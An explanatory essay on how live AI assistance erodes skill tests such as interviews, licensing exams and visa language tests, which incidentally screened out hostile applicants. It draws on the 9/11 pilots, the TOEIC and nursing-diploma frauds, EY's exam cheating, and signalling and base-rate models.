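# How AI Assistance Weakens Skill Tests That Also Worked as Security Checks

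## How can a test of skill also work as a security check?

Before an organisation gives somebody a job, a licence, a visa or a login, it usually makes that person pass a check. Many of these checks are skill tests, such as job interviews, licensing exams, language tests and the exams for professional certificates. Few organisations have counted these tests among their security controls, which are meant to keep hostile people out or limit the harm they can do once inside. But skill used to take years to acquire and was hard to fake, so the tests turned away some hostile people as a side effect, along with the many who could not do the work. Software that supplies the answers weakens this protection, even if nobody decides to remove a safeguard.

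Different organizations run these tests, and passing them brings different things. Employers run their own interviews. A software company might set a coding exercise, discuss the answer over video, and send a laptop to the successful candidate. Licensing exams are a legal requirement for doing the work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, issued a commercial pilot certificate in April 1999 to Hani Hanjour, who flew one of the airliners hijacked on September 11, 2001, according to *The Attack Looms*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official report on the attacks. Governments use language tests to help decide who may immigrate or study. Britain, for instance, asks most applicants for a skilled-worker visa to prove their English, often through an approved test. Private bodies issue most certificates. ISC2, an association of security professionals, awards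 its CISSP certificate to people who pass an exam and, as a rule, can show five years of paid work in the field. Employers then treat the certificate as evidence when they hire.

### Ability, identity, assistance and intent

An organisation may want to know four things about a person before letting them in: whether they can do the work (ability), whether they are the person named on the form (identity), whether they did the test unaided (assistance), and whether they mean harm (intent). Examiners design skill tests to measure only ability. They usually care about identity and assistance too, because a mark earned by somebody else does not measure the candidate's ability.

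A proxy is a person who sits a test, attends an interview or lends an identity for someone else. When a proxy sits an exam, the score can be accurate and still be useless to the employer, because it describes the wrong person. The defence is identity proofing, which establishes that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the person presenting it. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes validation, which confirms that the documents are authentic and describe a real person, from verification, which confirms that the applicant is that person. Someone carrying a stolen but genuine passport may well pass validation, so catching them depends on verification. Over a video link, verification often means comparing a face with a photograph, so NIST also defines liveness detection, which measures bodily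 features or reactions to judge whether the camera is capturing a living person who is present.

Proctoring is the supervision of an exam to stop cheating, including getting help from others. In a test centre, a proctor checks documents at the door and then watches the room. In remote proctoring, the candidate takes the exam at home, supervised by camera, monitoring software and human watchers. Interviews rarely have a proctor. The interviewer asks the questions and watches the candidate at the same time, which for a long time seemed enough because the candidate had little chance to get help between sentences.

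A flying test doesn't show what a pilot plans to do with an aircraft, and American law deals with that in a separate step. Under the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, as later amended, a flight school may not train anyone who is not a US citizen or national until the federal government has vetted that person as a possible security threat (Justia, *Transportation Security Administration May 1, 2024*, 2024). The rule had an interim version from 2004, and the Transportation Security Administration published the final version on May 1, 2024, with effect from July 30 (TSA, 2024). The vetting comes before the training and doesn't depend on how well the candidate flies.

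### Hostile applicants and unqualified ones

A hostile applicant intends to harm the organisation or use its access for someone else's purposes, while an unqualified applicant cannot do the work. People confuse the two because the same test often screens out both. But a well-trained spy is hostile and qualified, and a graduate who buys exam answers to keep a job offer is unqualified but means no harm.

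The score on a skill test can stop hostile applicants only if they are also unqualified. In a hypothetical pool of 100 hostile applicants, 80 lack the skill, and the test fails 90% of those 80, stopping 72 people. Of the 28 who get in, 20 are competent, so a test that caught every unskilled applicant would stop only eight more. If help during the test cuts the failure rate among the unskilled from 90% to 30%, the test stops only 24 of the same 100 applicants.

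Both unskilled and hostile people can do damage after getting in. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider threat as the potential for an insider to use their authorised access to an organisation, or their understanding of it, to harm it. The definition covers complacent and unintentional harm as well as malice, so it includes an honest administrator who wipes a customer database through ignorance. A skill test guards directly against that person. It only ever protected indirectly against hostile insiders, and much of that protection came from the years of preparation behind the score.

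### How slow training filtered out hostile people

Because training was slow, a hostile organisation could field few trained people. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, says training capacity was a "major bottleneck" for North Korea's remote-worker fraud. Al Qaeda had the same shortage when preparing for September 11. It sent Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar to California in January 2000 to learn English and then to fly. Neither spoke much English, if any. Tutoring did not help, and by the end of May they had given up. The 9/11 Commission calls their lack of English an "insurmountable barrier" to flight training. Zacarias Moussaoui, whom the plot's organiser had sent to Malaysia for flight training, found no school there that he liked. Ramzi Binalshibh, another intended pilot, could not get an American visa, for reasons that had nothing to do with skill.

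Al Qaeda needed another pilot and found Hanjour, who was already licensed, in an Afghan camp. He had begun flight training in the United States in the 1990s and did not earn his commercial certificate until 1999. The organiser then needed only a few days to teach him the code words.

The same history shows how little this filter could do against a group with money and patience. Mohamed Atta and Marwan al Shehhi arrived in the early summer of 2000 and passed the private pilot test by mid-August. They failed an instrument-flying exam in early October, returned to their old school, and had their commercial licences by mid-December. Al Qaeda's paymaster in Dubai wired them $114,500 between late June and mid-September. Hazmi and Mihdhar never became pilots, but both still took part as hijackers. The skill tests reduced the supply of pilots, which seems to be the most anyone can claim for them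 here.

Scarcity works by leaving hostile people unqualified. Qualified people may also be deterred from doing harm because, after years of training, they have something to lose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, though about mass violence, chiefly with biological weapons, rather than hiring. He reasons that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the two "may even be negatively correlated". He argues that anyone able to release a plague is probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career, a stable and disciplined personality, and "a lot to lose", and is therefore unlikely to want to kill strangers at great risk to their own future.

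That portrait mixes deterrence, the fear of losing the career, with selection, the likelihood that someone consumed by a grievance would never have finished the doctorate. Both also apply, more weakly, to ordinary skill tests. An accountant caught stealing client data may lose a licence that took years to earn, whereas someone who passed the exam with borrowed answers has put in little effort and has little to lose.

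Amodei supports the correlation with a plausible character sketch rather than data, and he names exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, was a biodefence researcher. The cult Aum Shinrikyo obtained sarin and killed 14 people with it in Tokyo. Ivins is the most difficult case for an employer, because his credentials were real and his field gave him a reason to be near the material. The argument holds best for a person acting alone, because an organisation that sends an operative can supply its own rewards. The September 11 pilots, for example, were not deterred by the prospect of losing a career in aviation.

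Study and work also leave records and witnesses. Schools keep enrolment files, former employers can answer questions, and instructors remember odd students. When an Arabic-speaking pilot at a San Diego flying club told Hazmi and Mihdhar that they would start on small planes, they asked where they could train on jets right away. He thought they were joking or dreaming. Other instructors recalled that the pair took no interest in takeoffs or landings. An instructor in Sarasota said that Atta and Shehhi were rude and aggressive and sometimes fought him for the controls.

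Those recollections came to light too late to stop anyone. Moussaoui's suspicious behaviour at a Minnesota flight school did lead to his detention in August 2001, before the attacks, and top CIA officials received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". But the agency's Counterterrorist Center had not listed telltale signs, such as suspects seeking training on large jets, so the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight — and Hindsight* concludes that the warning system was not looking for this kind of information. Witnesses help only if they notice something and somebody collects what they saw. Hazmi's housemate in San Diego had friendly contacts in the local police and the FBI but noticed nothing he thought worth reporting.

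### What the screening standards list

If organisations had deliberately relied on skill tests for security, standards for vetting staff would be a natural place to find them. The international standard for information security controls, ISO/IEC 27002 (ISO, 2022), recommends background checks on all candidates before they join. Where the law permits, these should cover references, the accuracy of the CV, claimed academic and professional qualifications, and identity. Critical roles call for closer checks, such as credit or criminal records. The list includes no interview, exam or other test of skill. For people hired into security jobs, ISO tells the organisation to confirm their competence and, as a separate item, that they "can be trusted to take on the role".

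Confirming qualifications comes closest to a skill test. An employer who calls the university or licensing board can confirm that it awarded the certificate, but not that the holder sat the exam in person or without help. A cheat with a genuine certificate therefore passes as easily as an honest candidate. *People Controls*, which gives implementation guidance for the companion standard ISO/IEC 27001, suggests much the same elements: identification checks, CV reviews, checks of qualifications and character references.

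American federal guidance is more explicit that screening concerns character. NIST's requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information describe screening as an assessment of a person's conduct, integrity, judgment, loyalty, reliability and stability, which NIST sums up as trustworthiness. Its larger catalogue of controls, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, gives background investigations and agency checks as its examples of screening. CISA revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, adding material on AI, remote work, access control and visitor screening, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the AI material covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive.

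Some security managers may have valued hard interviews even though these lists omit them, and ISO's stated aim, that staff should be "eligible and suitable", is loose enough to include competence. But organisations review the controls they have written down. If a company followed these documents to the letter and its interview became easier to pass, it would have no reason to notice that it had lost some protection against hostile applicants as well as some accuracy in judging skill.

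### What AI tools can do for a candidate in late 2026

Live AI assistance is software that picks up spoken or displayed questions during an interview or exam and supplies answers. As of late 2026, it can answer a spoken question fluently on the candidate's screen within seconds. It can also write working code, explain it line by line, and translate in both directions while people talk. Other tools alter a person's face or voice during a live call. NIST uses the term injection attack for feeding false material, such as a forged video of a user, into an identity check.

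In 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives who could not otherwise write basic code or communicate professionally in English were passing technical interviews with help from its own AI and then keeping the jobs.

AI-generated answers, code and translations make unsupervised candidates look more skilled than they are. An altered face or voice makes it easier for a proxy to get past the identity check. These tools let a hostile person pass without the skill or a skilled accomplice, though they don't make anyone more or less hostile. Most of them need a device within the candidate's reach, so they are little help to someone in a test centre with empty pockets and a proctor in the room.

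## How well did these checks keep people out before AI?

AI help can only remove protection that skill tests actually provided. The evidence from before chatbots comes mostly from hiring studies and fraud investigations. Both suggest that the tests were useful for sorting people by ability but failed badly whenever somebody organised a way around them.

### How accurately interviews picked good workers

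Psychologists grade a hiring method by its validity coefficient, the correlation between candidates' scores and a measure of their job performance, usually a supervisor's rating. A coefficient of 0 means the scores don't predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

Raw correlations between hiring scores and job performance come out too low for two reasons. Supervisors rate performance imperfectly, and employers see only the performance of people they hired. If they hired only high scorers, the scores vary too little to show the full correlation, a problem called range restriction. Researchers adjust their figures upwards for both problems. In structured interviews, every candidate gets the same planned questions and the interviewer marks the answers against a scale. An influential 1994 analysis found a raw correlation of 0.28 for these interviews. Correcting for imperfect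 ratings raised it to 0.37, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that the correction in the last step was usually far too large. Many of the underlying studies tested current employees whom the employer had chosen by some other method, and choosing people by one method barely narrows the spread of their scores on another. The right correction in such studies is generally below 10%, but analysts had been adding about 40% to interview figures. The table compares the revised estimates with those in Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's standard 1998 summary.

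| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample (doing a piece of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Suppose an employer hires the better-scoring half of its candidates, and that scores and performance both follow bell curves. With a structured interview, which has a coefficient of 0.42, about 64 of every 100 people hired would be in the better-performing half of the candidates. With an unstructured interview, the number would be about 56, and with a coin toss, 50. Results also vary a lot between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues estimate that in about one setting in ten, the coefficient is below 0.18 for structured interviews and roughly zero for unstructured ones.

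Oh, Le and Roth (2023) disputed the revision in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenging the reasoning for leaving out the range correction in studies of existing staff. The dispute matters less here than it does to psychologists, because even the old figure of 0.51 would raise the 64 good hires only to about 67.

These numbers don't measure intent. A fraudulent worker who wants to keep drawing a salary has good reason to do the job well, and North Korean workers were fraudulently getting remote jobs before chatbots existed. A validity study would count a fraudulent hire who did the job well as a success for the interview.

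### Proxies and read-out answers in visa tests

From April 2011, Britain required most student visa applicants to pass an approved English test. One approved test was the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), owned by the American non-profit Educational Testing Service (ETS). In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* exposed organised cheating at two British TOEIC centres. According to the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, the centres supplied English speakers to take the speaking test in place of the candidates, and staff read out the answers to the multiple-choice papers.

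Impersonation and leaked answers both defeated the test, and both depended on the people running the centres. Stricter document checks would have achieved little when the staff doing the checking took part in the fraud. By the time of the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), 31 defendants from six organised crime groups had stood trial, and courts had convicted 25.

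After the broadcast, ETS ran voice recognition software over its recordings to look for the same voice under different names, and two human listeners checked each case the software flagged. Of roughly 58,000 tests taken in Britain between 2011 and 2014, ETS declared 33,663 invalid and 22,476 questionable, and cleared 2,222. The scores also suggest large-scale fraud, since 92% of the people with invalid results scored like fluent speakers, while the scores of the people ETS cleared had a normal spread.

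The Home Office, which runs immigration, revoked the visas of people with invalid results, and for two years it did so without an expert opinion on whether the voice evidence was sound. ETS had never used voice recognition on this test before. It ran no pilot and had no control group, so nobody could say how often the method flagged an honest candidate.

Experts later disagreed about how often the accusations were wrong. One commissioned by the National Union of Students said in 2015 that the software could have erred in up to 20% of cases and the listeners in up to 30%. The Home Office's own expert put the share of innocent people among the accused at well under 1%. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used, and both had few recordings to listen to. Even a 1% error rate would mean that more than 300 people were wrongly accused.

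The auditors found results that did not fit the accusations well. ETS had marked 100 speaking tests as invalid even though their scores fell below the level required for study, which would be surprising if hired English speakers had taken them. Thousands of other suspects had done badly on the multiple-choice papers, even though staff had allegedly read them the answers.

Nobody knows how many of the people accused of cheating on the test were innocent. By March 2019 at least 11,000 people who had taken it had left Britain, about 2,500 of them by force, though some of the others may have left for unrelated reasons. People with invalid or questionable certificates won about 3,600 appeals, some 40% of those that courts decided. Many of these appeals were decided on human rights grounds, such as the right to family life, so winning did not always mean that the person was cleared of cheating.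 The Home Office studied its reasons for losing in only the first 385 cases. In 17% of them the appellant had proved to be innocent, and in another 57% the cheating was not proven.

A language test can also fail when no candidate cheats. IELTS is another English test used for visas and university entry. In June 2026 the exams regulator Ofqual fined it £875,000 because faults in an automated system had led to wrong marks on nearly 100,000 tests, according to Times Higher Education's *IELTS fined £875,000 over marking failures* (2026).

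### Bought diplomas and shared answer keys

American nurses must complete approved training and then pass the national board exam to get a licence. In January 2023 federal prosecutors in Florida charged 25 people over the sale of more than 7,600 false diplomas and transcripts from three nursing schools. The buyers paid $114 million between 2016 and 2021, according to the Associated Press' *Over 7,600 fraudulent nursing degrees are circulating in the American healthcare system* (2023).

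Buyers got past the training requirement by paying school insiders for false papers. The schools were real and state-approved, so an employer who called one to confirm a diploma could have been told it was valid. The buyers still had to take the exam, and most failed. The Associated Press reports that about 2,400 passed, a little under a third, while Becker's Hospital Review's *37% of nurses in degree scheme passed NCLEX, feds say* puts the number at about 2,800. The failures also drew attention to the sellers. Two of the schools closed because so many of their students failed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three defendants sentenced in fraudulent nursing diploma scheme*.

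In a later prosecution, a much larger share of buyers had passed the exam. The owner of two other Florida schools, who pleaded guilty in 2026, provided 2,956 false diplomas between April 2018 and October 2025, and about 2,274 of the buyers (77%) passed. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Owner of Two South Florida Nursing Schools Pleads Guilty*, does not explain the difference. Buyers' prior knowledge may be part of the reason. Many buyers in the first case already worked in health care, for example as nursing assistants, and some held a lower grade of nursing licence. Such people may well know enough to pass the exam, but passing it cannot replace the supervised clinical training they skipped.

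As of January 2023, investigators had not found that any of the nurses had harmed a patient. As with the visa tests, honest people also came under suspicion. DC Health's letter *Operation Nightingale* (2023) pointed out that the schools had some legitimate graduates.

Staff at the accounting firm EY cheated on professional exams by sharing the answers. In June 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, fined the firm $100 million, the SEC's largest penalty ever against an audit firm (*Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating*, 2022). According to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022), 49 audit staff sent or received answer keys to the ethics exams for certified public accountants between 2017 and 2021. Hundreds more cheated on the courses that accountants must take to keep their licences. Between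 2012 and 2015, over 200 staff had exploited a software flaw that could let someone pass after answering only one question correctly.

This is the only case in which a regulator describes the exam as a filter for something close to character. The SEC says the ethics exams exist to keep out accountants who do not sufficiently understand their ethical responsibilities. But the staff who cheated already worked at a trusted firm, and many told the firm's investigators that they did it because they were busy or had failed repeatedly. The cheating came to light because a whistleblower reported the software flaw and an employee reported receiving an answer key in 2019. Between those reports, EY issued repeated warnings but added no controls to detect cheating.

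### Were these tests ever security controls?

A sceptic can conclude from this that skill tests never protected anyone from hostile people. Thousands of applicants paid to get through, and as far as anyone knows they wanted a visa or a job, so the cases include no example of a test stopping an attacker. The vetting standards don't list skill tests as screening measures, and the sceptic would agree with leaving them out.

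Research on insiders supports this view, because much of the harm starts after hiring. Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles* reports that the most common motive for insider attacks on critical infrastructure was revenge after something had gone wrong at work. Dark Reading's *Data Security* reports that more than half of the insiders who sabotaged computer systems were former employees, who got back in through hidden entry points or accounts that had not been disabled. In over 70% of intellectual property thefts, the thief took the material within 30 days of announcing a resignation. Interviews cannot detect a grudge that a candidate does not yet hold, and a harder coding test would not prevent any of this harm. Closing accounts on an employee's last day would prevent some of it.

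That argument is strong for ordinary employees who turn against their employer but weaker for infiltrators, because the research covers only people who got in. Even if hard interviews had turned away every would-be infiltrator for 20 years, the files would still contain many cases involving angry former employees.

A check that lets some people through can still be worth having, because it can make an attempt too expensive for others who would otherwise try. The expected cost of getting in is the price of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. In the first nursing case, the average false diploma cost $15,000, but fewer than a third of the buyers passed the exam, so together they spent about $47,500 for every buyer who passed. The exam let 2,400 of them through but still roughly tripled the cost of getting in. If 77% had passed, as in the later case, the cost per pass would have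 been about $19,500.

Getting round a test used to take accomplices as well as money. The visa fraud needed proxies and corrupt staff at the centres, and the diploma trade needed school owners, a registrar and recruiters. Any of these people could talk or attract the police, a risk that is much lower for a person cheating alone.

High costs do little to stop a well-funded opponent, as Al Qaeda's pilots showed. Honest applicants also have to spend money on fees and years on study, and some of the visa students lost their courses and their right to stay in Britain. The argument therefore supports only the fairly small claim that skill tests kept out some hostile people who had little money, patience or help, though hardly anyone designed the tests for that purpose.

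### The hostile applicants nobody counted

Nobody knows how many hostile applicants skill tests turned away, because no counts have been published. An employer who rejects a candidate for weak code records only that reason. A failed infiltrator looks like any other failed candidate, and the employer has no reason to spend money telling them apart. The share of hostile people among all applicants is also unknown, and without it, even a precise failure rate for unskilled candidates can't be used to calculate how many attackers the tests stopped.

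The fraud cases have the opposite gap, since they include only the schemes that somebody discovered. *Panorama* found the visa fraud three years after the test became compulsory, and EY's investigators had a colleague's tip. Other tests may have failed as badly without a journalist or whistleblower to reveal it. The known cases are also not a representative sample, because they came to light for being large or careless.

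Some of the missing data would not be hard to collect. When investigators identify a fraudulent worker's false names and email addresses, companies that keep old applications could search for them and note the stage at which the worker failed. An employer could also have testers, some skilled and some not, apply under invented identities, and record which ones the interview stopped and which ones the background check stopped. For the results to be valid, hiring managers could not know about the test. It would also have to include the old interview format as well as the new one from the start, because a measurement taken only now would already include any effect AI has had on the failure rate.

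## How does AI help change what passing a test proves?

Nobody has counted the hostile applicants whom skill tests turned away, so any estimate of how much protection AI removes has to start from theory. Economists' standard explanation of why an employer can trust a test result also shows when the result stops meaning anything.

### Why passing has to cost the unskilled more

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence compared hiring someone to buying a lottery ticket. The employer cannot see beforehand how good a worker is and may not find out for some time after hiring, so it has to judge by the applicant's visible attributes. Applicants cannot change some of these, such as their age or a past criminal record. They can acquire others, such as education, which Spence calls signals. Acquiring a signal involves time and mental strain as well as money.

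A costly signal is evidence of ability that employers believe because people without the ability find it hard to produce. Anyone willing to spend the necessary money or effort can acquire one, so employers learn something from it only if able people need to spend less than everyone else.

Spence's example has two groups of workers, one producing 1 each and the other 2. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker a half. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with a required amount of education and 1 to everybody else, so meeting the requirement raises anyone's pay by 1. If the requirement is between one and two units, meeting it costs a less productive worker more than 1 and a more productive worker less than 1, so only the more productive workers meet it. Education therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though it teaches them nothing useful.

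A skill test can work the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that passing is worth 100 to an applicant because of the job that follows. A skilled applicant needs only a little revision, which reduces that gain by 20 and leaves them 80 better off. An unskilled applicant would have to learn the trade or pay an accomplice, which would reduce the gain by 150 and leave them 50 worse off. The unskilled applicant therefore doesn't try, and the employer can treat a pass as proof of skill.

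Suppose live AI assistance cuts the effort of passing to 10 units for a skilled applicant and 15 for an unskilled one. The skilled applicant then gains 90 by passing and the unskilled one gains 85, so both pass. Passing now shows only that the candidate wanted the job enough to put in 10 or 15 units of effort.

Even with AI, the test takes skilled applicants less effort than unskilled ones, 10 units compared with 15, and an employer could in principle use that difference. If effort rises in proportion to the test's length, a test eight times as long would take 80 and 120 units, and unskilled applicants would stay away again. But skilled applicants would need four times the effort they needed before AI, and few employers can make an interview eight times as long. If AI reduces the effort to 10 units for both groups, a longer test can't separate them.

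A test that has stopped sorting people can also stay in place for years. Spence describes a stable situation in which employers assume that anyone without the qualification is unproductive, so everyone gets it if it is easy enough to get. Because nobody applies without it, employers never find out whether their assumption was right.

### Does AI help the able more, or everyone equally?

The fall from 150 to 15 was an assumption. How much AI actually narrows the gap depends on whom it helps and which part of the work it helps with.

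Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, published a model of this in April 2026. They studied contests in which people compete to build the best machine-learning software, and they apply the same reasoning to hiring. Each contestant has a private level of ability and divides their effort between two kinds of work. Creative effort means things like reframing the problem or inventing a method. Mechanistic effort means running standard tools and trying settings until the score improves. The judge sees only the final performance, which on average is

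performance = f(a, θ) + g(b, γ)

where a is creative effort, θ is the contestant's ability, b is mechanistic effort, and γ is how capable the available AI is.

The results depend on three assumptions: abler people produce more with the same creative effort, mechanistic effort produces the same for everyone, and better AI makes each hour of mechanistic effort more productive but not creative effort.

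Contestants spend each hour on whatever adds most to their score. While AI is weak, everyone does some creative work, so abler people reach any given score with less effort, and the ranking reveals ability. As AI improves, the least able switch entirely to mechanistic work and their scores bunch together, while the ablest still stand out. Past a certain level of AI capability, even the ablest contestant does best by leaving everything to the tools. Any given score then takes everyone the same effort, so Spence's condition fails and the ranking reveals nothing about ability.

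Screening still works in this model as long as ability earns something that the tools don't supply. Qiu and colleagues use the term "performance manipulation" for when competition pushes contestants to put in more mechanistic effort but no more creative effort. In their model, the least able contestants do this and the most able don't. They also note that the point at which screening collapses moves further away if AI makes the most able people better at their work, and closer if reliance on AI erodes their skills.

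Their evidence comes from 28 contests held between 2010 and 2021 on the competition website Kaggle. The researchers used a language model to label the techniques in about 1,350 submissions as creative or mechanistic. After adjusting for differences between contests, expert coders used about 0.4 more creative techniques than non-experts, against an average of 0.94, but the number of mechanistic techniques did not differ detectably. Creative techniques also seemed to raise experts' scores more, though that difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The labels are rough: only 63% of the first model's "creative" labels matched those of a stronger model, whose labels the researchers then used. The contests also took place before the public had chatbots, so the data can support the assumption about the two kinds of effort but can't test the predicted collapse.

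The model's weakest assumption is that AI does not do creative work. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) points out that AI can now make progress on long-standing problems in several fields of mathematics. If AI also does the creative part, and does it equally well for everyone, scores will stop revealing ability sooner than the model predicts.

AI may instead help experts more, and then a test can become more informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models applicants who gain different amounts from AI. The gap between good and bad applications widens if experts gain much more than non-experts, and shrinks if non-experts gain more. In the paper's experiments, run in 2023, 343 job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches in a field they knew and in one they didn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Evaluators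 with experience in the field judged whether each writer was an expert. Their errors were 4–9% larger on average when writers had access to ChatGPT. But they judged writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurately, because ChatGPT helped the experts in that group more than the non-experts.

That average loss is modest, but the tools were from 2023 and the evaluators knew which pitches involved ChatGPT, whereas employers usually don't. Field data suggest a larger effect. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that well-written proposals on a freelancing site stopped predicting who got hired.

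An unequal boost from AI weakens a test most when the size of the boost is unrelated to ability at the job. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that skilled applicants score 70 unaided and unskilled ones score 40. If AI adds 30 points to everyone's score, the employer can raise the pass mark by 30 and separate the two groups as well as before. But if AI adds between 0 and 60 points, depending on how cleverly each person uses it, a score of 85 could come from either group. A pass mark just above 100 would exclude every unskilled applicant, but also about half of the skilled ones.

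In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) prove a general version of this. They assume that, among applicants with equal credentials, talent for polishing an application is unrelated to talent for the job. As differences in the talent for polishing grow without limit, the value of the application materials falls to zero under any hiring rule. Employers then do best to choose on credentials and work history alone.

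That may be sensible advice for finding good workers, but it is riskier as a defence. In the model, employers see credentials and work history accurately, but an employer who relied on credentials alone would have accepted the false diplomas in the Florida nursing cases.

When AI makes a test easier to pass, it also affects how many people learn the skill. In Pal and Park's model, applicants for academic jobs choose between studying their field deeply and using AI to produce many papers without understanding them. Recruiters see the papers and the result of an interview. Applicants who understand the field always pass the interview, while the others fail with probability τ. If a job is worth W and deep study takes extra effort valued at δ, deep study is worth W − δ and the AI route is worth (1 − τ)W on average. Deep study is therefore worthwhile only if τW is at least δ. If W is 100 and δ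 is 20, applicants have a reason to study deeply only if the interview fails at least one in five of those who don't understand the field.

If recruiters care mostly about the number of papers, all applicants end up using AI instead of studying. If recruiters care about understanding but expect nobody to have it, they hire no one, and they cannot tell an applicant who studied from one who pretended and got lucky. For security, this would mean that fewer applicants have the records and witnesses that slow training leaves behind. A hostile applicant without them stands out less if many honest applicants also lack them.

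### What a pass says about hostility

These models are about ability. An organisation worried about infiltrators wants to know how likely it is that someone who passed is hostile, and that depends heavily on the base rate, the share of hostile people among all applicants before any check. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer:

hostile share of those who pass = hostile passes ÷ (hostile passes + honest passes)

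In another invented example, 1,000 people apply, 10 of them are hostile, and honest applicants pass half the time, so 495 honest applicants pass. If hostile applicants pass 2% of the time, an average of 0.2 get through, and about 0.04% of those who pass are hostile, or one in 2,500. If AI help raises the hostile pass rate to 40%, an average of four get through, and the hostile share rises to about 0.8%, or one in 125.

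Over 99% of those who pass are honest in both cases, so a manager reading the list would notice nothing. But at the new pass rate, the employer is 20 times as likely to pick a hostile person from it. If it fills 50 posts at random from those who passed, it can expect one hostile hire in every 50 rounds of hiring at the old pass rate, and about two in every five rounds at the new one.

The value of a pass as evidence has fallen even more clearly. Before the test, any applicant had a 1% chance of being hostile. Passing used to lower that chance to 0.04%, but with AI help it lowers it only to 0.8%. If hostile and honest applicants passed equally often, the employer would learn nothing about intent from a pass.

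Honest applicants use AI as well. If their pass rate rose to 80%, the hostile share of those who pass would fall back to about 0.5%, but the same four hostile people would get through, and the employer would need another way to choose among nearly 800 people.

One response would be to look for hostile people directly, but that is difficult because they are rare. Axelsson (2000), writing about computer security, gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate. If the disease affects roughly one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people outnumber the real cases.

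The same problem affects lie detectors. *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (National Academies, 2002) advised the US government not to rely on the polygraph to find spies among applicants or staff, because the results are too inaccurate for that purpose. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) says the errors of any such test depend on its accuracy, the threshold for calling a result positive, and the base rate.

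Suppose an employer applied a hostility detector that was right 90% of the time to the 499 people who passed with AI in the example above. The detector would flag three or four of the four hostile people and about 50 honest ones. The skill test avoided this problem because it rejected hostile people for lack of skill, without anyone being accused of hostility.

### Better attempts and more attempts

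AI can raise the chance that a single attempt succeeds, for example by assisting a candidate live during an interview. It can also let the same few people make many more attempts by writing hundreds of tailored applications.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is 0.02, so the test stops 98 attempts out of 100. If a hostile organisation makes 100 attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 87%. If AI help raises p to 0.4, four attempts give the same chance.

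The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, which depends on why the pass rate is 2%. If each attempt has a small chance of success through luck, such as an easy question or a tired interviewer, one person who applies 100 times has an 87% chance of getting in. If the rate is 2% because only two in every 100 operatives have the skill, an unskilled person would fail every time, and the organisation would have to send 100 different people. AI help matters more in the second case because it gives a chance to people who had none.

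More hostile applications also raise the base rate. The table extends the Bayes example by keeping honest applicants at 990 and increasing hostile applications from 10 to 100.

| Hostile applications | Hostile applicants pass 2% of the time | Hostile applicants pass 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% of passes are hostile | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 7.5% |

If hostile applicants submit ten times as many applications, their share of passes becomes about ten times as large. Better answers alone make it about 20 times as large. Together, the two changes raise the hostile share from one pass in 2,500 to about one in 13.

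The two effects call for different defences. If an exam board allows only three sittings, a candidate with a 2% chance of passing each one has about a 6% chance of passing at least once. If the chance per sitting is 40%, the total rises to 78%, so the cap barely helps. A cap also works only if the board can recognise someone who returns under another name. Employers have even less control, because someone they reject can apply to another company, and the hostile organisation may not care which company lets its people in.

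### Information about skill and protection against intruders

A skill test can lose its value as evidence of ability and still work equally well as a security check, and the reverse can also happen. Spence notes in a footnote that the cost of a signal can vary with one kind of capability and not another. An applicant's honesty is even less related to what the test measures.

If a company lets its programmers use AI all day, a candidate who passes the interview with the same tools may do the job as well as the interview suggested. The company loses little information about performance, and allowing AI in the interview may even be wise. But an intruder who could never have written the code alone can now also pass the interview and do good work once hired.

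AI help may not let more hostile applicants pass if they were already competent. An intelligence service that recruits trained engineers gains little from AI help with a coding test, so the employer will hire more weak programmers than before, but not more spies.

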